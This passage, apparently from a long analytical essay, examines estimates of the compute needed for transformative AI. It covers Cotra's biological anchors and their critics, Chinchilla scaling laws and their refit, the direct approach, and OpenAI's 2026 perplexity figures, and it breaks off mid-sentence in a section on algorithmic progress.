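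She then adjusted this estimate for what companies had already done. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar had already used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, so if that much were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 and gave less weight to values up to 10^27, which moved the lifetime median to about 10^28.

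Developers have since passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the lifetime figure, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much if the estimate for it is right. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which is still less than the estimate for Grok 4.

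None of these models has been transformative, so matching the computation of a human childhood hasn't been enough with the methods developers have used. This is evidence against the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which machine learning is about as efficient as human learning.

It is much weaker evidence about Cotra's version. Grok 4's estimated training compute is a twentieth of her 10^28 median, but that median assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms had become more than twenty times as efficient by the time xAI trained Grok 4, its effective compute was above the median. Even that would not contradict her version, since half of the distribution lies above the median.

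The large training runs also don't rule out that 10^24 FLOP could be enough with a better algorithm. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, every adult brain developed its abilities with about that much computation, although it started with what evolution had provided. Much of the disagreement over all the anchors is about whether that starting point or the learning contributed more.

### The neural network anchors

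Cotra put 65% of her probability on the three neural network anchors. They borrow only the brain's speed from biology and get the rest from machine learning:

```
training FLOP = F × H × D

F = FLOP per subjective second, about 10^16
H = effective horizon length, in subjective seconds
D = number of data points, about 1,700 × P^0.8
P = number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14
```

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra set F ten times higher than her estimate for the brain because she expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than natural ones. She estimated the number of parameters from how much computation existing networks do per parameter, assuming that the model would act a few times a second, about as often as people speak words or react to events. The formula for the number of data points extrapolates from how much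 training data smaller networks needed.

The effective horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second or so is enough. For running a company, it could take years to find out. Cotra considered everything from one second to a billion seconds plausible, and divided this range into three parts with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. With the middle value, the formula gives:

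```
10^16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP
```

Her reported median for the medium horizon is several times lower, at 3 × 10^34, because she ran full distributions through the formula rather than single values. The published figures are also heavily rounded. The three horizon medians are about 1,000 times apart, so the compute medians should be too, but hers are about 3,000 times apart. The published figures are precise to a factor of ten at best.

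Cotra expected a long horizon mainly because people learn new skills much faster than the standard training algorithm does. AlphaStar, for instance, played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. A model that could take over arbitrary jobs or do original research would have to learn as efficiently as people do. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to write an algorithm that does this, so training would have to find one, a process known as meta-learning. Our own ability to learn presumably evolved through selection over whole lifetimes. If training has to do something similar, each data point may be months or years long.

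Training can also get by with a shorter horizon in several ways. People can reward behavior that they expect to work out well later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together to make a complicated decision. Reasoning models such as o1 do something like this, which is probably evidence for the shorter horizons. Skills learned over minutes may carry over to tasks that take days.

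If training needs a mixture of short and long experiences, small differences in the mixture have a huge effect. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and the compute requirement rises by the same factor, about 150,000. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and neuroscience does little to reduce it.

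### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched over genomes rather than every possible arrangement of synapses. Perhaps a training run could also search over something that small. Cotra kept the brain's computing speed, set the number of parameters near 750 million, and assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years, because a genome's effects take at least that long to become clear.

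She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. It would have to do millions of operations with each parameter at every step, while ordinary networks do 1 to 100. She found it more plausible that the genome shows how much a normal network has to learn from very long experiences, and that the network would learn the rest from shorter ones.

Cotra also tested both kinds of anchor on a smaller problem: training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. With an hour-long horizon and a network somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, the neural network formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost around $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If the number of parameters only had to match a mouse's genome, the cost would have been a few million dollars, and she thought somebody would probably have succeeded already. This is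 one reason she gave the genome anchor a weight of only 10%.

The evolution anchor drops the formula and counts the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago:

```
10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^41 FLOP
```

The population and speed figures are for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber larger animals. Cotra estimates that even today, nematodes collectively do about as much computing as all human brains. She could have lowered the total, because engineers don't need such large populations and can test for intelligence far more directly than survival in the wild does. She didn't, partly because she might have missed other computation, such as the activity inside cells before neurons evolved.

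### Whether machines pay nature's costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the amount of computation nature used is very weak evidence about when engineers will build AI, because they will build it in a different way.

Simple cases support him. A person might take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 6 × 10^16 FLOP in that minute, while a computer can do the multiplication with a single FLOP. The brain uses so much more because it evolved for other things. If some of what people do at work is like this, a machine could do it with a tiny fraction of the computation.

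Cotra would reply that human technology is usually less efficient than nature's, as the comparison of manufacturing costs suggests. In that comparison, our machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. But these figures are averages over technologies that have little to do with thinking, and AlphaStar shows how hard they are to apply. It needed about 10,000 human lifetimes of practice, yet because its network was so small, its training took only a tenth of the computation that a brain does in one lifetime. AlphaStar was therefore arguably more efficient than a person in its use of computation, at least at StarCraft, though it needed far more experience.

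Yudkowsky also argued that biological estimates have a bad record. His essay opens with Moravec's 1988 book, which projected human-level AI for about 2010. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's 1980s estimate of the requirement, but human-level AI didn't follow.

That failure counts less against Cotra than it seems to, because she was estimating a different quantity. Moravec and Kurzweil mainly asked when computers would be able to run a mind, and both needed separate arguments for where the software would come from. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to produce the software by training, which is many orders of magnitude more. Her forecast also seems to have been too late. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judges that her median date of around 2050 is no longer plausible, although most of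 the assumptions her critics attacked have held up. A method that gives dates too early in one case and too late in another is unreliable, but it has no consistent bias to correct for.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he treated this as separate from his objection to her method. Someone can accept his objection without concluding that AI will need less compute than she estimated.

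Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks biology can inform forecasts if forecasters choose the right comparison. He argues that training a model is much more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution. In his view, evolution did roughly what AI researchers do when they design a learning algorithm, and nobody counts the researchers' work as part of a training run's FLOP. He would therefore start by multiplying Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed by a billion seconds, and he thinks a sufficiently brain-like algorithm might need only about 10^24 FLOP.

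The small size of the genome supports Byrnes's argument. Its 750 million bytes can't specify the strengths of 10^14 or more synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But a few hundred million bytes could hold a very good learning algorithm, and evolution may have needed an enormous search to find it.

Cotra's argument that companies would already have built such a system doesn't settle this either, because it applies to the algorithms companies had in 2020, while Byrnes is talking about an algorithm that people may not have discovered yet. Both can be right, since training might take 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods and 10^24 with a method that works more like a brain. They would still disagree about how soon anyone is likely to find the better method, and studying the brain's speed doesn't help much with that.

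### Objections to the evolution anchor

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main criticisms of the 10^41 figure. Most of them would raise it:

- The figure leaves out the environment. Animals evolved by interacting with the world and with each other, so anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate their surroundings as well. Nuño Sempere's estimates for this start at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and go above 4 × 10^29, which would make no visible difference to a total of 10^41. Another critic, who considered simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules, arrived at 10^60.
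- Evolution may have been lucky. We can only look back on a planet where intelligence did evolve, and if it usually doesn't, then Earth's history understates what the search normally costs. Ege Erdil suggests that this could add up to six orders of magnitude.
- Jennifer Lin points out that evolution also searched over ways of building brains, which a count of the neurons' activity leaves out. She doesn't put a number on this.

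Marius Hobbhahn makes the opposite objection. He argues that evolution searches very inefficiently because it tries random changes and keeps whatever survives, while modern training calculates which way to adjust each parameter. He would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

The estimates differ enormously, partly because critics are answering different questions. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution actually used from the computation people would need to produce intelligence by a similar process. A molecular simulation of the Earth is relevant only to the first, and no developer would run one. The second matters more for forecasting AI, and Hobbhahn's objection seems stronger there. Cotra makes a similar point with AlphaStar, whose entire training used less computation than one second of evolution. If evolution were a fair guide to what machine learning can do, AlphaStar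 should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to set an upper limit by converting the energy Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. If they assume that living things compute as efficiently as a human brain, they get about 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and with the efficiency of the whole human body they get 2 × 10^40. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure, which would mean she overestimated.

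A rough calculation gives a much higher limit than these. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so 10^16 seconds of it would support nearly 10^47 FLOP at that efficiency, about a million times their higher figure. There is a mistake somewhere unless they counted only a small fraction of the sunlight or assumed a much less efficient brain. Either way, the available energy doesn't show that 10^41 is too high.

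### What the anchors can bound

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He finds it useful for setting limits on a forecast, though it can't single out a date. The anchors can also limit estimates of the compute requirement without giving an exact figure, but they are much better at setting an upper limit than a lower one.

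The evolution anchor is a soft upper limit because if evolution's blind search produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers should need no more. Cotra gave a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low. She thought 25% was also defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more. The limit could still fail if intelligence on Earth was a fluke, if the environment takes too much computation to simulate, or if researchers don't know how to use that much computation. Yudkowsky also raises the last possibility in his essay, since ignorance of how to build AI might waste more computation than any inefficiency in nature.

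A limit of 10^41 FLOP is also too high to be very useful in practice, because it is about 200 trillion times the estimated compute of Grok 4. The long-horizon anchor lowers the limit to about 10^38. Cotra gave that limit a probability of 80%, though she could see how someone might put it closer to a third. Below that level, the estimates depend mostly on the horizon length and on how data needs grow with model size. Her weights put the middle of the combined distribution near the medium-horizon figure, around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, but a forecaster who expects short horizons to be enough could reasonably start a thousand times lower.

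The anchors don't provide a lower limit. The computation in a human lifetime shows at most what can be enough, and a better design might need less. Cotra based her floor of 10^23 FLOP on what companies had failed to build, and it applied only to the algorithms of 2020. She expected that later algorithms might need even less. When a larger training run falls short of transformative AI, it raises the floor for the methods it used, but better methods can lower the floor again.

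## Estimating the requirement from scaling laws

The other main way to estimate the requirement starts from AI models instead of brains. A language model's pretraining loss falls predictably as developers add compute, so a forecaster who knows how low the loss must be for some ability can calculate the compute needed to reach it. Researchers understand the relation between compute and loss fairly well, but they know much less about what loss a given ability requires, and this causes most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

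### The loss formula

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, training text and compute increase. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Models of the time were built along these lines. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

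Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), showed that this was bad advice. They worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes, and fitted a formula to the results:

```
loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N = number of parameters
D = number of training tokens
```

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited text. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

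Both penalties shrink at similar rates, so a developer should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion. This led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. To test the idea, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, a model four times as large, and did better on most tests.

*Agentic Large Language Models* says that the 2020 team erred partly by extrapolating from the early stages of training runs, which made large models trained on little text look better than they were. Later researchers traced much of the discrepancy to how the team had counted the parameters of small models.

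The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published make it easy to see what more compute buys. Suppose a developer builds Chinchilla, then multiplies both its parameters and its training text by ten:

```
loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N = 70 billion,  D = 1.4 trillion:  1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94
N = 700 billion, D = 14 trillion:   1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81
```

By the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, compute rises a hundredfold, from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The reducible loss halves, from 0.247 to 0.124, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute. The total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. How much that improvement matters depends on what the model can do at the lower loss that it couldn't do at the higher one, which the formula doesn't predict.

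### The dispute over the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways, and the formula was the third. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gave 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods each gave more than 60 billion.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. They reconstructed the data from the published plots and fitted the formula again. The original team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and the constants printed in the paper were rounded enough to bias the predictions. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that it would have taken more than 600,000 experiments to justify them. The refit is:

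```
loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366
```

For Gopher's budget, these constants give an ideal size of about 70 billion parameters, which is Chinchilla's actual size. The rule of thumb therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust. It holds because α and β are close to each other, and when they are, the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes with scale.

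Forecasters use the formula for something harder, which is predicting the loss of models far larger than any in the data. Here the two fits differ quite a lot:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Reducible loss left after a hundredfold rise in compute | 50% | 44% |
| Extra compute to cut reducible loss tenfold | 10^6.5 | 10^5.6 |

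With the original constants, a developer could reach a loss of 1.81 using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount Meta and others have already used to train single models. With the refitted constants, no amount of compute would achieve that loss. Judged by eye, both formulas fit the same experimental data about equally well, and their predictions diverge only when extrapolated beyond that data.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting the Chinchilla formula to training runs that used less compute and predicting the loss of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

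Developers also no longer follow the rule of 20. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio for this reason. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would have that ratio and use the same compute as Chinchilla. By the refit, its reducible loss would be about 0.21, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. Matching Chinchilla's loss at the same ratio would take about six times as much compute by the refit, but only about twice as much by the original fit. So a forecaster who estimates the compute for a given loss from the models companies sell will get a figure several times higher than the minimum.

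### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, proposed the "direct approach", a way to estimate a compute requirement from a model's loss. They asked how long a text has to be before a judge can tell whether a person or a model wrote it. They argued that if nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can do at least the paper-writing part of a scientist's job.

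Suppose an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time and knows exactly how likely a person, or the model, would be to write each token. Every token adds a little evidence. When a person wrote the text, the average evidence per token equals the model's reducible loss, because this measures how much worse the model predicts human writing than a perfect predictor would. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 95% sure needs evidence adding up to about 2.9, the natural logarithm of 19-to-1 odds:

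```
text length = 2.9 ÷ reducible loss

Chinchilla: 2.9 ÷ 0.247 ≈ 12 tokens
```

An ideal judge could therefore catch Chinchilla in about a sentence. To last ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the reducible loss. If the developer always splits compute between parameters and text in the best way, the exponents of the original fit give the cost:

```
reducible loss falls as compute^(−αβ/(α+β))

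αβ/(α+β) = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

compute for ten times the length = 10^(1/0.154) ≈ 10^6.5 times as much
```

Each tenfold increase in length therefore requires about three million times as much compute. Going from a sentence to a 10,000-token scientific paper takes nearly three such increases, which would put the requirement near 10^43 FLOP, higher than the estimate for all of evolution.

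Human judges are much worse than the ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a factor for how much more text a person needs to reach the same confidence. The answer depends heavily on this factor. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the two versions of the formula give these requirements, rounded to the nearest power of ten:

| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | FLOP, original fit | FLOP, refit |
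|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 10^43 | 10^39 |
| 10 times as much | 10^36 | 10^33 |
| 50 times as much | 10^32 | 10^30 |
| 100 times as much | 10^30 | 10^28 |

This range is about as wide as the one Cotra got from brains and evolution. The direct approach replaces her uncertainty about the horizon length with uncertainty about how perceptive a human reader is, which an experiment could at least measure. But the choice of text length matters just as much. A forecaster who thinks 1,000 tokens is long enough can lower the requirement by another factor of three million.

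Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as an upper bound, because a model doesn't have to write like a person to do a person's job. To become indistinguishable from human authors, it has to reproduce their habits, favorite phrases and common mistakes, and much of its training would go into learning these. A model that writes good papers in an obviously mechanical style would fail the test. The calculation also assumes that the developer trains the model only on ordinary text, while reinforcement learning and better algorithms should reduce the compute needed for the same abilities.

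The bound could fail, though. If the judge is human, a model only has to convince the reader, and a convincing paper can be wrong. An ideal judge would notice that the results are wrong, but the requirement would then be so high that the bound would rule out very little. Science also involves a lot of work that never appears in the paper, such as running experiments and dropping ideas that fail.

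The supply of text is another problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^30 FLOP needs nearly two quadrillion tokens. Patel and Han say frontier training sets hold hundreds of trillions, and they point out that people are not producing another internet's worth of text. The formula assumes that every extra token is as useful as the ones before. If developers have to repeat old text or use less useful synthetic text, they will need more compute than the formula predicts.

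### Which loss goes with which ability

The direct approach tried to predict ability from loss using theory. Researchers could also observe what models can do at each level of loss, but until recently the leading companies kept their loss figures secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that most other techniques make use of what is already there. He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure and to agree on common safety limits based on it.

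The figures are log-perplexities, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with an example. A model is given the words "I really like", and we look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.99 therefore means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens is about 37%.

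OpenAI measured all the models on the same text, taken from its own codebase. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki connected with each level:

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
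| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expected to bring further transformative abilities |

These numbers can't go into the Chinchilla formula, because OpenAI measured them on different text. They are lower than Chinchilla's loss mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary writing.

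The loss changed little between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics, with the average probability of the right token rising by only seven percentage points. One reason small changes can matter is that errors multiply over long tasks. In the earlier example of a twenty-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 36% to 82%. Another reason is that most tokens in a program or a proof are easy, so changes in the few hard ones that determine whether it works barely show in the average.

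Nobody derived the table's right-hand column in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Yudkowsky remarked after the publication that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects something important to happen between 0.68 and 0.70, but he can't name the abilities, and according to 杨 he thinks people don't yet have the tests to assess them. A forecaster estimating the compute needed for transformative AI would have to decide whether that range is low enough, and the series gives little help.

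Even with a target loss, the forecaster would still need to know the lowest loss that is possible on OpenAI's text. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows this floor, and that small reductions close to it might bring very large gains in intelligence. It also makes a huge difference to compute. The exponent from the original Chinchilla fit gives a rough idea:

| Assumed lowest possible loss | Compute increase from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute increase from 0.76 to 0.69 |
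|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 2× |
| 0.50 | 19× | 8× |
| 0.65 | 270× | 700× |

A floor of zero is impossible because nobody can predict code perfectly, and the exponent for OpenAI's current models is probably different. But with the algorithms held fixed, the same step to the next window could take eight times as much compute or several hundred times. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing each model's training compute. Raschka asked for a plot of this, with training FLOP in place of release dates.

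### The acceleration in 2026

The decline in the series also suddenly sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed this change for METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They excluded an internal OpenAI model and fitted two straight lines to the rest of the series, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll.

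Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.69 in about five months if the faster rate continued, or in a little over three years at the old rate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the acceleration is the start of a new trend or a single jump.

Pachocki leans toward the first possibility. He thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing ideas for the training algorithms.

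gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues for the second. By this account, OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have had a backlog of better methods and more chips than its last successful training run had used, and could scale up quickly several times in a row. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

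The shape of the curve before 2026 fits this fairly well. GPT-4 scored 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 almost three years later, as Mowshowitz points out. The "slow" trend of 0.022 a year is mostly one early drop followed by a long flat stretch. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had already scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. This suggests that more compute was still lowering the loss during the flat years, and that OpenAI mostly chose, or had, to build on smaller models. Two jumps with a plateau between them are weak evidence about the long-run rate.

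The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text, which is text the models didn't see in training. Such an artifact could arise in at least two ways. Newer models might have trained on code that resembles OpenAI's own, which would lower their loss on this particular text without making them much better at anything else. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for this, comparisons between models from before and after the change would be inaccurate, and the graph may hide some progress in the flat years. The token change wouldn't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

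Two other measures of ability, METR's own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, show no break when OpenAI's loss started falling faster. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. They think models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat. OpenAI's models may have improved more through lower loss in some periods and more through better use of long outputs in others.

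The earlier history of the index supports them. Its slope did roughly double for OpenAI's models, but in 2024, when the loss was flat. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points this out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), adding that Anthropic's models had a similar single speedup in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

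Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out much of what makes models capable. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so there was less contrast. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the curves don't show which has the better base model.

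Anthropic's steadier curve is some evidence for gw's explanation, a backlog at OpenAI, since that would affect mainly OpenAI. If AI-assisted research or a widely known new method had caused the acceleration, Anthropic's curve would probably show a break of similar size. The evidence is weak because Anthropic may have had the same advances earlier and more gradually.

### From compute to task length

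Some forecasters compare training compute directly with what models can do, rather than with loss. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a LessWrong post, combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across models with both figures, task length was about five times greater for every tenfold increase in compute. Using only the four GPT models with available data gave a better fit but a smaller increase, of 3.2 times.

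The post's author extended the fivefold line to some very long tasks:

- 10^31 FLOP for tasks that take a person about two and a half months
- 10^35 FLOP for tasks that take a person 100 years
- 10^37 FLOP for tasks that take a person 5,000 years

The author took 10^31 FLOP, from 500,000 units of Nvidia's GB300 running for a year, as the most that anyone could hope for, and concluded that superintelligence was a long way off without a breakthrough. That figure is generous, because each unit would have to be about 700 times as fast as an H100. The calculation is correct only if a "unit" is a whole rack of 72 chips, which would mean 36 million chips in all.

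The slope alone makes these extrapolations very uncertain. For tasks a thousand times longer, the fivefold line implies about 20,000 times as much compute, and the GPT-only line about 800,000 times.

A bigger problem is that algorithms improved over the same years, so the line overstates how much of the gain came from compute. The author acknowledged this, citing Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model with about the same training compute as GPT-3.5 but a much longer time horizon. Task length was more closely related to a model's release date than to its compute. One respondent suggested that this was partly because the data included only frontier models, and that the link with compute would look stronger if someone trained well-designed models of many sizes.

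Models released since then do not fit the line, which predicts a time horizon of less than an hour for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less compute than that, and the best of them can handle far longer tasks. The figures of 10^35 and 10^37 FLOP are therefore much too high as estimates of what current methods need.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for part of the difference. A reply to the post noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both used a lot of it, were already above the line through the earlier GPT models. Another LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, attributes the faster growth in task length to reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in compute. On this view, the speedup happens only once, and if it ended soon, it would have moved the long-term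 trend forward by less than a year. A line fitted to the catch-up years would then overestimate the gain from each additional FLOP.

In another reply, a commenter tried to fix the problem by using effective compute, with rough guesses from o3 for each OpenAI model. The commenter estimated that month-long tasks would need about 3,000 times the effective compute of o3, which would be reached in early 2029 if effective compute grew tenfold a year. This method is better suited to the question, but the commenter conceded that the inputs didn't really make sense, since nobody outside OpenAI knew the true figures.

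### Whether more of the same is enough

All of these methods assume that advanced AI lies somewhere along the scaling curve, which some researchers have long denied. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling laws are just observations that may stop holding, and that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding them. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that models trained on text lack a proper model of the physical world and can't plan well, and that more text and compute won't fix this. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, argued that scaling adds skills without adding much ability to handle new problems.

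If they are right, the formulas can still predict loss correctly. A model could approach the lowest possible loss without ever becoming generally intelligent, and there would be no compute requirement to calculate.

Pachocki essentially answers that prediction requires understanding. To predict the last line of a proof, a model has to follow the proof, and once it has learned everything easy about language, following the argument is one of the few ways left to lower the loss. Raschka also replies to the narrower claim that pretraining had stopped improving. The losses of 2026 are strong evidence against that claim, though it was reasonable for outsiders to suspect it during OpenAI's flat stretch from 2023 to late 2025.

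Chollet's puzzles were less of an obstacle than many expected. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them, and in December 2024 o3 scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much compute it used. This result partly supports both sides. The same general approach produced the missing ability, but o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so scaling up pretraining alone doesn't explain the improvement.

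The mathematical results of 2026 are harder for the sceptics to explain. Models have solved problems that researchers had worked on for years without success, so the solutions can't have been in the training text. The claim that they only recombine what people have already written now seems untenable, at least in mathematics. But these models had extensive reinforcement learning too, so their success doesn't show that a low enough loss would have been sufficient by itself.

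The objection still applies to abilities that text records poorly, such as physical skills or learning a particular job over several years. Low loss on OpenAI's code is good evidence about programming and probably about mathematics, but weak evidence about running a company. A forecaster can account for this, as Cotra did, by assigning some probability to the case where no amount of compute is enough with the available methods. That probability should be small for a system that only has to automate AI research, and considerably larger for one that has to do every remote job.

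## Adjusting the requirement for better algorithms

Brains and scaling laws both give a compute requirement for the algorithms of a particular year, which the forecaster then has to divide by the algorithmic gain since that year. The gain compounds, so a modest difference in the assumed rate soon becomes a large one:

```
requirement in the base year: 10^28 FLOP

after five years at 1.7× a year: ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP
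after five years at 3× a year:   ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP
after five years at 6× a year:   ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP
```

The training run would still use more computing power than Grok 4's is estimated to have used at the slowest of these rates, and about half as much as that of Google's 2022 model PaLM at the fastest. Researchers have published estimates close to each of the three rates, and some that are much faster. Some older forecasts put advanced AI too late partly because they assumed too slow a rate.

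### Holding performance fixed

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers first choose a level of performance to hold fixed. For image classifiers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on a standard set of photographs. In 2020 they reported that by 2019 a newer design could be trained to the same accuracy with 44 times less compute. The requirement had halved every 16 months, which is a fall of about 1.7× a year. The measurement is unusually direct because people had actually trained both kinds of network to that accuracy. But it covers only one task, at a level of accuracy that was long out of date by 2019.

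Language models rarely come in such convenient pairs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues instead collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which the same compute goes further each year. They found that the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months:

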